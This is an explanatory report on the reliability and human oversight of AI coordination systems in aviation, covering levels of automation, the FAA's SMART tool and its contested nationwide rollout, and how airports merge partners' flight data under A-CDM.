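# Reliability and oversight of AI systems that coordinate critical infrastructure out of users' sight

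## What a background coordination system is, and who does not see it

Airports, railways, air traffic networks and power grids depend on many organisations whose separate plans have to fit together. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly helps coordinate these plans. It gathers the organisations' records, forecasts where the day's plan will break down, and proposes or makes changes. The people who depend on the service seldom know the software is there. According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Airport Industry* (2026), some airports have begun to use AI, but most, including many smaller ones, still rely on traditional systems, partly because an airport cannot stop work while engineers replace them.

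### One late aircraft

Suppose an aircraft due at a busy airport at 17:10 will land forty minutes late. It was due to leave again at 18:00 with new passengers but now cannot be ready before about 18:40. Another aircraft needs its gate at 18:15, so someone has to decide which of the two parks elsewhere. The crew for the next flight may reach their legal limit on working hours before they get home, and the airline would then have to find a reserve crew. Thirty passengers on board have onward flights, and the airline can hold those flights or rebook the passengers. A handler can drive a few of their bags straight to the next aircraft, but probably not all. The late aircraft will also miss its departure slot, the period the air traffic authority has reserved for its take-off, and the next free slot may be at 19:05.

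Different organisations make these decisions. Typically the airport assigns the gate, the airline looks after crew and connections, a ground handling company moves the bags and the air traffic authority issues the slot. Each decision affects the others. Parking away from the terminal frees the gate but adds a bus ride, which may make passengers miss the two connecting flights the airline has just held for them. But if the new slot is at 19:05, nobody needs to rush the aircraft out by 18:40, and a slower bus might not delay its departure. An airport like this is a hub, a place where many services meet and delay passes from one to another.

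A coordination system is software that combines data from several organisations, forecasts how an operation will unfold and proposes or makes changes to it. For the late aircraft, it combines the landing estimate, gate plan, crew roster and bag count. It estimates when the aircraft will actually be ready and which connections will fail, then chooses a gate, a slot and a list of flights to hold that work tolerably well together. The AI is mostly predictive, learning patterns from past records, and has little to do with the chatbots that answer passengers' questions.

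### Coordination and safety control

Controllers keep aircraft or trains apart by directing them in real time. A coordination system works earlier, from minutes to days ahead, and affects how much traffic reaches the controller and in what order. In air traffic, the two jobs often fall to different people. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company that builds SMART, the planning tool for United States air traffic, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool is for traffic managers, who look after the airspace as a whole, and that controllers remain in charge of separation. This fits the tool's stated aim, which FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes as cutting delays and cancellations rather than improving safety.

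When a coordination system makes a mistake, the result is usually waste rather than a collision, because the controller still keeps the vehicles apart. An aircraft waits for a gate, or a train stands outside a station while its passengers miss their connection.

But both jobs depend on capacity, which is the number of movements an airport, sector or line can handle in a given time. A plan that assumes too much capacity leaves controllers with more traffic than they can comfortably manage. In January 2025, for example, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, listed among the contributing factors an unsustainable arrival rate and airline scheduling practices that regularly strained the tower's staff and degraded safety over time. The Eno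 Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* explains that tighter spacing between arrivals leaves controllers less time to spot and resolve conflicts. They coped partly by sending some aircraft to a second runway, which relieved the main one but made flight paths cross.

Scheduling was only one of many factors in the collision. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) also lists a helicopter route too close to an approach path and too much reliance on pilots to keep their distance by eye. The accident shows how a timetable can use up a controller's margin, though it is not evidence about AI. A coordination system that found room for three more arrivals an hour would draw on the same margin. Such a system can also give controllers some time back by spreading out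 arrivals that would otherwise bunch together. Leaders of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs American air traffic control, expect SMART to do this, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

### Four degrees of authority

Coordination systems differ in how much they can do before a person steps in. Four degrees are enough for most purposes, and the example of the late aircraft's gate can illustrate them.

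| Degree of authority | What happens to the gate | Place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | The screen shows that two aircraft need gate 14 at 18:15, perhaps with all the free gates; a planner works out what to do | 1–2 |
| Recommends | The system proposes gate 22, and nothing changes until someone accepts | 3–5 |
| Acts unless vetoed | The system announces the move to gate 22 and makes it two minutes later if nobody objects | 6 |
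| Acts alone | The system moves the aircraft to gate 22, and staff learn of it afterwards or not at all | 7–10 |

These degrees come from the classic scale of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The scale goes back to Sheridan's earlier work and runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it acts with no human involvement. The version with four degrees loses some detail but is easier to apply to a real control room.

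A recommendation is a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it. The reviewer, who accepts or rejects it, works for the operator, the organisation that runs the infrastructure. An override is a human decision to reject or reverse what the system proposed or did. According to the FAA, SMART makes recommendations. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the agency as promising that its staff review every recommendation and that local leaders at air traffic facilities can accept or decline it.

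*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, lists all ten levels in its version of the scale. At level 7 the system acts and then informs the user. At level 8 it informs the user only on request, and at level 9 only if it determines that this is necessary. The system has the same power to act at all three levels, but the user is told less at each higher level, which matters a good deal for systems that operate out of sight.

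The same chapter advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should at most suggest a preferred option. Read strictly, this limits automation to level 4, so the system could not carry out a change even after a reviewer clicks to approve it. The chapter allows high levels for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. A single coordination system may therefore reasonably have different levels of authority for different tasks, reassigning a baggage belt by itself but only recommending a new route around a storm.

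Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level, which complicates the assurance that a human decides. "The machine never makes a decision," Buckendorf told his interviewer, and that may be true of the last two stages. But the reviewer chooses using data that software has assembled and a forecast that it has produced. If the forecast puts the storm in the wrong place, a careful reviewer who reasons correctly from it can still approve a bad route.

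### Who does not see the system

A background coordination system is out of some people's sight, but someone always sees it. The supplier (the company that builds or hosts it) knows the software well, and the reviewer sees it on a screen. Other people see less of it, for different reasons.

Travellers have no access to the system and see only its output. When the departure board changes from gate 14 to gate 22, they cannot tell from the new number whether a planner chose it, a program chose it, or a planner accepted a program's proposal.

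Front-line staff such as gate agents, baggage crews and controllers are closer to the system, but they work with plans that have already been changed and may not know how the changes came about. When SMART went into use, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said it had taken no part in the design, testing or implementation, and so could not comment on the effect on its members' work. The union was complaining about its lack of involvement, and individual controllers may well have known more than it did. But the union was the body best placed to collect their experience, and it had no earlier work on the system to draw on.

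Partner organisations supply data and receive changes. A ground handling company might report when its crew will finish loading and receive a new parking position, without learning how the system weighed its crew's time against an airline's connections. Some systems narrow this gap by giving partners a shared view of the traffic, as SMART is meant to do for airlines. But a partner that wants to dispute a result needs to know how the software ranks one flight against another, which a shared view of the traffic does not show.

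The last group is regulators, along with the legislators and auditors who oversee public operators. They are rarely in the control room, so they depend on what the operator tells them. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that 24 House Democrats complained to the FAA in November 2026 that it had not kept Congress informed of a large change in the scope of SMART's use. The FAA's head replied that industry organisations had asked for the wider trial, which does little to explain why Congress was not kept informed.

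The gap between people who see a problem and those who can fix it is older than AI. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that in May 2023, staff at the radar facility that handles approaches to Washington proposed a lower arrival rate for the airport, but the proposal never reached the managers who could have acted on it. A coordination system adds another place where this can happen, because a baggage crew may know that something is wrong while a supplier in another city controls the settings.

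### The case for the background, and what breakdown reveals

There is a reasonable argument for keeping such systems out of sight. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), the computer scientist Mark Weiser argued that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. When people learn something well, he wrote, they stop being aware of it and can think about other things. They take in a street sign, for example, without deliberately reading it. His best example is the car, whose manual might list 22 electric motors. A careful driver could perhaps notice each one starting, but there would be no point. Similarly, a traveller with a connection to catch wants to know where to walk, and an explanation of how gates are allocated would be a distraction.

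Weiser's argument applies only partly to coordination systems. The reader stops noticing his street sign because she has mastered it, and she can look at it again whenever she likes, whereas the traveller never learned the coordination system and has nothing to look at. Weiser also saw a danger in hidden computers, chiefly to privacy. He warned that employers, officials and marketing firms could misuse the information that makes these computers convenient, and he wanted designers to build in protection from the start.

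Suppliers now make a commercial case for AI that works out of sight. Jesper Schleimann, who heads business AI for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the software company SAP, argued in August 2026 that the greatest value of AI may lie behind the scenes. In TechRadar's *What airports can teach us about the power of invisible business AI*, he describes how airports change gates and reroute baggage, often before passengers notice a problem, using systems that nobody originally designed to work together. He says customers are "not massively bothered by the mechanics". SAP has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells business AI, but the view is probably right on an ordinary day. It is less convincing for a passenger who has just missed the last flight home because another aircraft got the gate. She is likely to care a great deal about how that decision was made, which is hard to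 reconstruct by then.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system for some 1,400 biologists in about 120 laboratories. Most of the biologists they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on. They explained this partly by arguing that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and the people who use it. A cook can take the water supply for granted, for example, while a plumber has to work on it. They also observed that working infrastructure is normally invisible and becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

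Hiding coordination systems would be fairly harmless if their serious faults exposed themselves. Complete outages do, but poor choices by a system that keeps running are much less obvious, since a late departure has many possible causes and the weather is always a plausible one. The FAA's design standard requires that automation failures be "unambiguously obvious to the user". That is a reasonable requirement for failures like a blank screen, but someone has to compare a forecast with what happened to notice that it is ten minutes too optimistic every Friday.

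Waiting for a breakdown may be the wrong way to learn about such a system. *Now You See It* (2021) questions how much failure can teach about infrastructure. It contrasts the idea that a technology works because of its original design with the idea that it works because people constantly maintain and repair it. On the maintenance view, some people see the system every day, including the technician who restores a failed data feed and the clerk who notices that two records describe the same flight. Their knowledge is available long before anything collapses.

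Reliability is how consistently a coordination system produces accurate data, sound forecasts and workable changes in real operating conditions, including bad ones. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a result and answer for it to the people it affected. Oversight is the practical ability of someone other than the supplier to see what the system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. An airport can have a very reliable system but no oversight of it if only the supplier's employees can check its forecasts.

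## SMART, the planning tool for United States air traffic

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is a coordination system supplied by the software company Air Space Intelligence. The FAA, which operates it, began using it on 21 September 2026. The system identifies where too many flights will need the same airspace at the same time, and suggests other routes or departure times before the congestion forms. Within ten weeks, the FAA had expanded its use from three airports to the whole country, and members of Congress had asked for a pause, an audit and answers to a long list of questions.

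### What goes in and what comes out

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the press release that announced the contract, explains why the agency wanted such a tool. Weather, airport capacity and other information sits in separate systems, so staff often have to consult several screens and spreadsheets. Airlines plan with different data and to different timelines. According to the FAA's public fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a conflict between plans may not show up until an aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. By then the aircraft can do little except wait or fly further.

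SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. MeriTalk also lists air traffic control communications. Staffing matters because a facility short of controllers can handle fewer aircraft, even in perfect weather. Public descriptions name only about ten kinds of data, though a single kind, such as weather, may well account for dozens of the streams.

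The software uses this to predict how many flights will need each part of the airspace and how many that part can handle. It produces a shared picture of the traffic, with forecasts and maps that show the weather over the flight paths. It also recommends new routes or different departure times, and updates these recommendations as conditions change. At the launch, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said staff were starting with "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advice for the agency's command centre, FedScoop reported.

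Officials have given very different accounts of how far ahead the tool forecasts. At the launch they spoke of hours, days and weeks. Earlier in the year, Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that they had six months in mind. Nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm six months ahead, so at that range the tool presumably relies on airline schedules, planned runway closures and the usual weather for the season. A forecast for the next three hours depends much more on where storms are now.

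The kind of AI SMART uses is less clear. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA. House Democrats worried in October that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a phrase that fits chatbots, which can invent facts, better than software that predicts traffic. Other lawmakers asked the FAA that month which models SMART uses. But a purely predictive tool can also mislead people, for example by forecasting forty arrivals in an hour when thirty is realistic.

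In its fact sheet, the FAA sets a goal of "zero delays at the start of the day" and expects SMART to make room for new airlines, cargo operators and advanced air mobility (air taxis and similar aircraft). Bedford also expects it to reduce controllers' workload, though extra flights would offset some of that reduction. The fact sheet also describes SMART as helping controllers keep aircraft apart, which is in some tension with the FAA's other description of it as a tool for reducing delays rather than improving safety.

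### SMART and the platform around it

SMART is part of a larger FAA purchase that also includes Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the replacement for the agency's ageing Traffic Flow Management System. The FAA uses the current system to balance the number of flights against capacity. FMDS will estimate present and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions. The June press release describes SMART as "an enhancement within FMDS" that will use this data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

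Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put the contract at $875 million over twelve years, a sum the aviation news site AVweb describes as a maximum. The contract pays for SMART and a second system, although lawmakers have described the sum as the cost of building SMART.

SMART went into use before FMDS, the system it enhances. Bedford told Congress in December that FMDS was still in development and that the FAA had picked out SMART as something it could test with airlines in the meantime, MeriTalk reported. The FAA had planned for FMDS to supply SMART's data, so SMART presumably gets at least some of its data another way for now. If so, the FAA will have to check SMART's performance again once FMDS is ready.

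Bedford also said that SMART runs separately from the systems in control towers and en-route centres, the 22 facilities that direct aircraft between airports. This separation should keep controllers' displays working if SMART breaks down or produces nonsense. The tool still affects controllers, though, because every reroute that a manager accepts sends an aircraft into a controller's airspace.

### The path of one recommendation

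For a flight due to leave Boston for Reagan National at 16:00, SMART might predict that storms will block part of the usual route by 17:00 and that the airspace beside the storms will fill up. It would then propose a route further west.

FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington look at the data first. They then send their recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). The command centre passes these on to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. If the managers accept, the Boston flight takes a route further west, and the controllers along the way keep it apart from other traffic as they would any other flight. If they decline, it keeps its old route unless somebody finds a better one.

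The specialists in Washington can stop a recommendation by not forwarding it, and the local manager can stop it by refusing. It is less clear whether the command centre checks proposals or only forwards them. Each hand-over also takes time. The delay hardly matters for a plan about the next morning, but a storm can move a long way while three offices review a proposal. The Boston flight would also cross the airspace of more than one facility, and Pope's outline does not cover what happens if one manager accepts the new route and the next refuses.

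In a letter to the FAA on 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and her colleagues asked how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give a recommendation, and whether they can still override it after local managers have accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Without a record of refusals, it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether managers accept nearly every recommendation. If they do, their freedom to refuse may provide less oversight than it appears to.

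### From contract to national use

In April 2026 The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that the FAA was quietly developing SMART and that Bedford was leading the project personally. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for the work. The FAA announced on 22 June that Air Space Intelligence had won, and was using the tool 91 days later.

The speed makes more sense if the software already existed. In the June press release, Buckendorf, the supplier's head, called the technology commercially proven and said major airlines were using it. But an airline mostly wants good routes for its own flights, while the FAA has to fit everyone's flights together, so success at an airline is only partial evidence that the software will work for the FAA.

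Daleo reported that the FAA had planned to begin with en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. It launched SMART for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports, though many of those flights presumably pass through that airspace. "We slow roll this," Duffy said at the launch, and he suggested that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas.

The letter of 9 October came less than three weeks later. Its 25 signatories were all Democrats, according to *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say* (Daleo, 2026). They asked the FAA to stop using SMART until the agency had explained how it tested the tool and who would be accountable if the tool contributed to an unsafe situation. They asked whether the FAA had formally decided to put SMART into service, who made that decision, and whether anyone had skipped a safety review to meet the launch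 date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage, and whether the FAA treats it as high-impact AI, a federal category that requires extra testing.

They objected partly to the location. The airspace around Washington is among the busiest in the country, and the collision of January 2025 happened there. The FAA's choice has some merit, since the agency would learn less from a trial in a quiet region, where the tool would have little congestion to prevent. But a busy region also leaves less room for mistakes, which is a reason to publish the safety assessment before starting. Representative Ocasio-Cortez complained in *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) that the FAA had not done so.

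Don Beyer, who represents a Virginia district near Washington, had called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. A conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, but he still helped lead the October letter, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. He said he supported demonstrating the tool's safety through controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, with the findings made public. This was more modest than demanding that the FAA abandon the tool, and would have given the agency a fairly clear way to satisfy him.

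On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both SMART and FMDS. According to MeriTalk, they want the GAO to look at how the FAA assessed the safety risks and how it plans to test and certify the systems. They also want to know whether the agency has set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability and monitors performance against them. They asked the GAO to cover staff training, work with the airlines and the choice of the first locations too.

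The lawmakers set no deadline for the audit. The GAO's recent audit of how the FAA handles threats such as radio jamming ran from April 2025 to September 2026. If an audit of SMART takes as long, the findings will appear in 2028, when the tool may well be in routine use.

The FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres on 10 November instead of pausing. House Democrats pointed out that this was day 50 of a planned 90-day validation, which would have run until 20 December. Duffy had promised in September that the expansion would be gradual, but it covered the whole country in a single step.

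### The 180 rerouted flights

The FAA announced its first results along with the expansion. According to AVweb, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help since the launch, and on average each one saved ten minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and roughly 14,000 gallons. Over 50 days, SMART helped reroute an average of between three and four flights a day across three large airports, which fits Bedford's description of subtle changes.

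The tool's performance is hard to judge from these figures. Neither Pope's report of the announcement nor AVweb's gives the number of recommendations SMART produced or the number managers refused. If staff used 180 of 200 recommendations, they evidently found the tool useful, but if they used 180 of 5,000, they ignored nearly all of them. The reports also don't specify whether the ten minutes is a measured saving or the difference between two forecasts, or whether other flights lost time to make room.

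The average saving of ten minutes could also include flights that lost time. If 90 flights saved half an hour and 90 lost ten minutes, the average would be the same. A sample of 180 flights is small. The announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, and two weeks later they were still asking how the FAA measured the reliability and use of SMART's recommendations.

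### Airlines, controllers and Congress

Before the launch, some airline officials questioned how quickly the FAA wanted to introduce SMART and how it would fit with existing procedures, according to AVweb. The FAA then limited the first phase. By the week of the launch, the large carriers were broadly in favour, with American, Delta and Southwest supporting a measured rollout. Scott Kirby, who runs United, said the tool could do more to reduce delays and cancellations than anything in decades, "if it works as we think it can". The carriers' trade association, Airlines for America, had backed the project in June.

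Airlines are well placed to judge whether a route saves fuel, so their support is some evidence in SMART's favor. But they also stand to gain most directly from shorter routes, and controllers, rather than airlines, would have to handle any awkward traffic a reroute creates. The airlines gave their support in September, when the FAA was still describing a gradual rollout.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association was more reserved. It said that it had played no part in SMART and that new technology should complement controllers' training, experience and judgment. The union was setting a condition for accepting new tools, not opposing them. The lawmakers who wrote in October were more critical, saying several sources had told them that front-line staff heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

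The FAA could reasonably argue that controllers need little training in SMART because they do not operate it. That argument is weaker for local managers, who have to know when to doubt a recommendation. Controllers could help them, since they are likely to be the first to notice that a certain kind of reroute causes trouble, but only if they know which reroutes came from SMART.

Twenty-four House Democrats sent the FAA a second letter on 24 November. They wrote that they had not yet received "any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it, CNA reported. They asked for the data behind the validation and the backup arrangements for a SMART outage. They also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which was caused by a telecommunications failure. The FAA says SMART did not contribute to it.

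The letter also cited reports that the FAA may have punished staff for warning that such a fast rollout could be unsafe. Public evidence for this serious allegation is thin so far, and neither CNA nor AVweb describes a particular case. If it is true, the harm goes beyond those employees, because staff warnings are one of the few ways outsiders can learn about faults in a system they cannot see. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, who had asked for an answer by 30 November, so it may have given them one that the public has not seen.

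The aviation subcommittee of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee held a hearing the next day. Bedford was the only witness, according to the committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)*. Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia asked him which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the project had its own safety officer and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he did not name any benchmarks. His reply addressed whether SMART might do harm, but an agency could be satisfied that the tool was harmless and still have no evidence that its recommendations were good. Johnson said he was worried that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

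Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, challenged the assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. He argued that the aviation unions should be confirming this if it is true, but "we are hearing the opposite". His argument has some merit, though unions can also have other reasons to object, such as their exclusion from the project. A controller on the witness list could have explained which procedures had changed, if any.

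Bedford did give one concrete example in the tool's favor. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights to Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around the storm. This is plausible, and it is the kind of problem the tool should help with. But the example is hypothetical, and the FAA would have a stronger case if it could point to a storm in which planners used SMART and fewer flights diverted than usual.

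### Who acts on the recommendations

Bedford's testimony also raised a more basic question. The FAA's accounts differ on who actually uses what SMART produces.

| Account | Who acts on SMART's output |
|---|---|
| June press release (FAA) | The FAA and airlines use a shared view to agree on routes and times |
| November expansion (Pope) | Local managers at FAA facilities accept or decline recommendations |
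| December hearing (MeriTalk) | Airlines look for better routes for the flight plans they submit to the FAA |

All three accounts could be true. An airline might use SMART in the morning to choose a route for the Boston flight, and an FAA manager might accept a further change in the afternoon. The manager is a public employee, and Congress can ask the agency to explain the manager's decision. But when an airline's dispatcher, the employee who plans its flights, picks a route that SMART suggested, the FAA may receive only a flight plan. It can still change the plan, but its staff in Warrenton and its local managers may never have seen that SMART recommended the route. The agency's promise that its staff review every recommendation would then need some qualification. The 180 reroutes could be of either kind or a mix of both.

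The difference affects what the national expansion involves. The announced extension to 22 en-route centres suggests that 22 control rooms would start using new software, but Bedford described something closer to a wider trial with airlines, who wanted to test the tool on routes outside the Washington region. If his description is more accurate, the centres had less to do than the announcement suggested, and some of the worry about controllers' training may be misplaced. But airline dispatchers would then do much of the reviewing, and they would need to know the tool's weak points at least as well as the FAA's local managers do.

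## Joining the records of many organisations

A coordination system has to combine records that many organisations keep for their own purposes before it can forecast anything. Public descriptions of SMART include little detail on how it combines its 200 or so data streams, but European airports have documented a similar process in detail, called Airport Collaborative Decision Making (A-CDM). It consists of agreed times, rules and data links and needs no AI, though several companies now sell AI tools to improve its data.

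### The partners and the times they exchange

The partners are the airport, the airlines, the ground handlers, air traffic control and EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which balances air traffic across Europe. Each has information that the others need. Under guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the airport reports which parking stand the aircraft will use, the fuel company reports when refuelling starts and ends, and the ground handler reports when cleaning is complete.

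The airline or its handler also supplies the target off-block time, when it expects the aircraft to be ready to leave, with the doors closed, the boarding bridge removed and a tug available. Air traffic control replies with a start-up time, when it expects to let the aircraft start its engines and push back. The start-up time allows for the runway queue, ground congestion and any take-off slot, and cannot be earlier than the target off-block time. Pickup and Huet, in *Airport – Collaborative Decision Making (A-CDM)*, a study for EUROCONTROL, call these two times the most important data in the process. Partners are supposed to keep them accurate to within five minutes.

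Airports without A-CDM have much less information. Nobody updates the published timetable when a flight is late, and airlines have to correct a flight plan only if the delay is 15 minutes or more.

### One flight through sixteen milestones

A-CDM divides a flight's progress into sixteen milestones, from the flight plan to take-off. Booth's EUROCONTROL presentation, *Airport – Collaborative Decision Making*, gives a worked example of an aircraft that arrives at Heathrow from Munich and is due to leave again at 19:50.

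| Time | Milestone | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 16:50 | 1. Flight plan becomes active | The software checks the plan against the airport slot |
| 17:50 | 2. Two hours before departure | A take-off slot of 20:30 enters the record |
| 18:00 | 3. Take-off from Munich | Estimates of landing, parking and departure all change |
| 18:40 | 4. Local radar update | The landing estimate becomes more accurate |
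| 19:00 | 5. Final approach | Handling staff go to the stand |
| 19:05 | 6. Landing | The actual time replaces the estimate |
| 19:10 | 7–8. Aircraft parks, handling starts | A minimum turnaround of 50 minutes gives a target time of 20:00 |
| 19:30 | 9. Final check of the target time | The handler confirms 20:00 |
| 19:40 | 10–11. Start-up time issued, boarding starts | Air traffic control gives 20:11 |
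| 19:58 | 12. Aircraft ready | The doors are closed |
| 20:10 | 13. Crew requests start-up | The software checks that the request is on time |
| 20:11 | 14. Start-up approved | The aircraft may push back |
| 20:12 | 15. Aircraft leaves the stand | An 18-minute taxi begins |
| 20:30 | 16. Take-off | The flight leaves the departure sequence |

The aircraft parked too late to leave at 19:50, but its takeoff slot was at 20:30 and the taxi took 18 minutes, so it did not need to leave the stand until 20:12. Without the shared times, the crew might have started the engines at 19:58 and burned fuel in a queue near the runway.

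Several milestones also act as checks. If boarding starts late, the handler has a warning that 20:00 is too optimistic. If the crew does not request start-up within five minutes of the agreed time, that time lapses and the handler must supply a new target.

### Making the records agree

The software first has to work out which records describe the same flight. An aircraft usually arrives under one flight number and leaves under another, so the software needs another identifier, such as the aircraft's registration, to link the two. Flight plans can also conflict. The system at Leipzig/Halle airport merges two flight plans into one record and corrects the discrepancies, according to a leaflet from Munich Airport (2022).

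Suppose an airline assigns a different aircraft to its 19:50 departure, but the combined record still links the flight to the original aircraft, which is arriving from Munich. Every entry describes a real aircraft and a plausible time. The forecast therefore uses the wrong aircraft and shows the flight ready at 20:00, although the new aircraft does not land until 19:45. Place names can cause similar confusion. Two waypoints with the same code contributed to the failure of Britain's flight-planning system in August 2023.

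Time zones and units also have to match. Munich is an hour ahead of London, so a take-off at 18:00 London time is recorded as 19:00 in Munich time. If the software treated the Munich time as London time, it would predict the aircraft's arrival an hour too late and might assign its stand to another flight. Aviation uses a single universal time largely to prevent this, but a staff roster or bus timetable may well use local time. Units can cause similar errors. A wind of 15 metres per second is about 29 knots. If it were entered as 15 knots, the wind would seem much weaker than it was, and the forecast would probably include more landings than the runway could handle.

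When sources conflict, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Booth notes that the local radar's landing estimate is more accurate than the Network Manager's, partly because it can include time spent circling in a holding pattern, so it makes sense to prefer the radar. Always using the latest message would be simpler, but it would let a delayed copy of the Network Manager's estimate replace the radar's. If the aircraft had to circle for 15 minutes, the forecast would still show it parked at 19:10, and the handling crew would wait at an empty stand.

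A value can also be correct when entered and wrong half an hour later. In Booth's example, a handler can accept an automatically calculated target time by doing nothing. A handler who is too busy to look at the screen also does nothing, so the record looks the same. Assaia, which sells a camera system for monitoring turnarounds, says handlers often forget to update the time. Schiphol's *How Deep Turnaround Enhances A-CDM Efficiency* (2024) says they typically lack the resources to do so. Schiphol also has a product to promote, but its explanation is plausible because handlers are busiest when a turnaround is going badly.

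The software can at least mark the age of each value. At 19:50, a target of 20:00 that was confirmed at 19:48 deserves more trust than one last updated at 19:10. If the software treats them alike, it may reserve a place in the runway queue for an aircraft that is still loading bags. *Influences on Aircraft TOBT Prediction Accuracy* (Groppe, 2011) reports that information from ramp staff five minutes into the turnaround could improve the prediction of the target time by 15 minutes.

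Finally, the software has to fill gaps, often with a standard value such as a default taxi time. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the estimate for a reported value. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) describes a riskier example from the United States. If a flight showed no activity for a certain time after its scheduled departure, the FAA's software assumed the airline had cancelled it. The software could therefore treat a late flight as cancelled, and the forecast would show its landing slot as free when the flight still needed it. A longer wait would reduce this error but leave cancelled flights in the forecast for longer.

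### Why partners withhold or shade data

These errors are accidental, but partners can also have reasons to report late or inaccurately. A handler might enter an optimistic target time to get an early place in the departure queue, then change it. A-CDM discourages this by checking whether the number of changes exceeds a local limit. A handler might also add a few spare minutes to the target time. The target is then easier to meet, but the forecast shows the stand occupied for longer than necessary.

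Airlines worry about their punctuality figures too. SITA, a supplier of airport software, says this makes many of them reluctant to adopt A-CDM. Booth's flight, for example, was ready at 19:58, eight minutes late, but left the stand at 20:12, 22 minutes late. The industry generally counts a flight as on time if it is less than 15 minutes late, so this one would count as late. SITA suggests measuring when the aircraft is ready instead. This would be fairer to the airline, though passengers would probably still consider the flight late.

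### How American airlines came to report cancellations

The clearest example of this problem comes from the United States, where the FAA introduced ground delay programmes after the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA gives each flight an arrival slot and holds it at its departure airport until it needs to leave to meet that slot. This is cheaper and safer than having aircraft circle near their destination.

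For years the FAA assigned landing slots in order of each flight's latest estimated arrival. Butler (1998), in *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management*, explains how this penalised airlines for reporting delays honestly. In her example, a flight due at 07:00 will be delayed 30 minutes by a mechanical problem, and the airport can land only one aircraft every ten minutes. If the airline reports the problem before the FAA assigns slots, the flight moves down the queue and lands at 08:10. It loses 40 minutes on top of the original 30, which airlines called a double penalty.

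The airline would have done better not to report the problem. On Butler's timetable, it would then have had slots at 07:00, 07:10 and 08:00 for its first three flights, and could have put its two working aircraft in the first two and the late one in the third. The three flights would have been 60 minutes late in total, compared with 110 minutes if it had reported the problem.

Cancellations created a similar problem. When an airline cancelled a flight and the FAA recalculated the queue, every flight behind it moved up, so competitors could gain more than the airline that had given up the slot. Airlines could report a cancellation to the FAA's command centre only by telephone or by sending a message that substituted one flight for another. Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, says the double penalty discouraged airlines from sending updated arrival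 times. The FAA therefore sometimes planned with estimates that the airlines knew were wrong.

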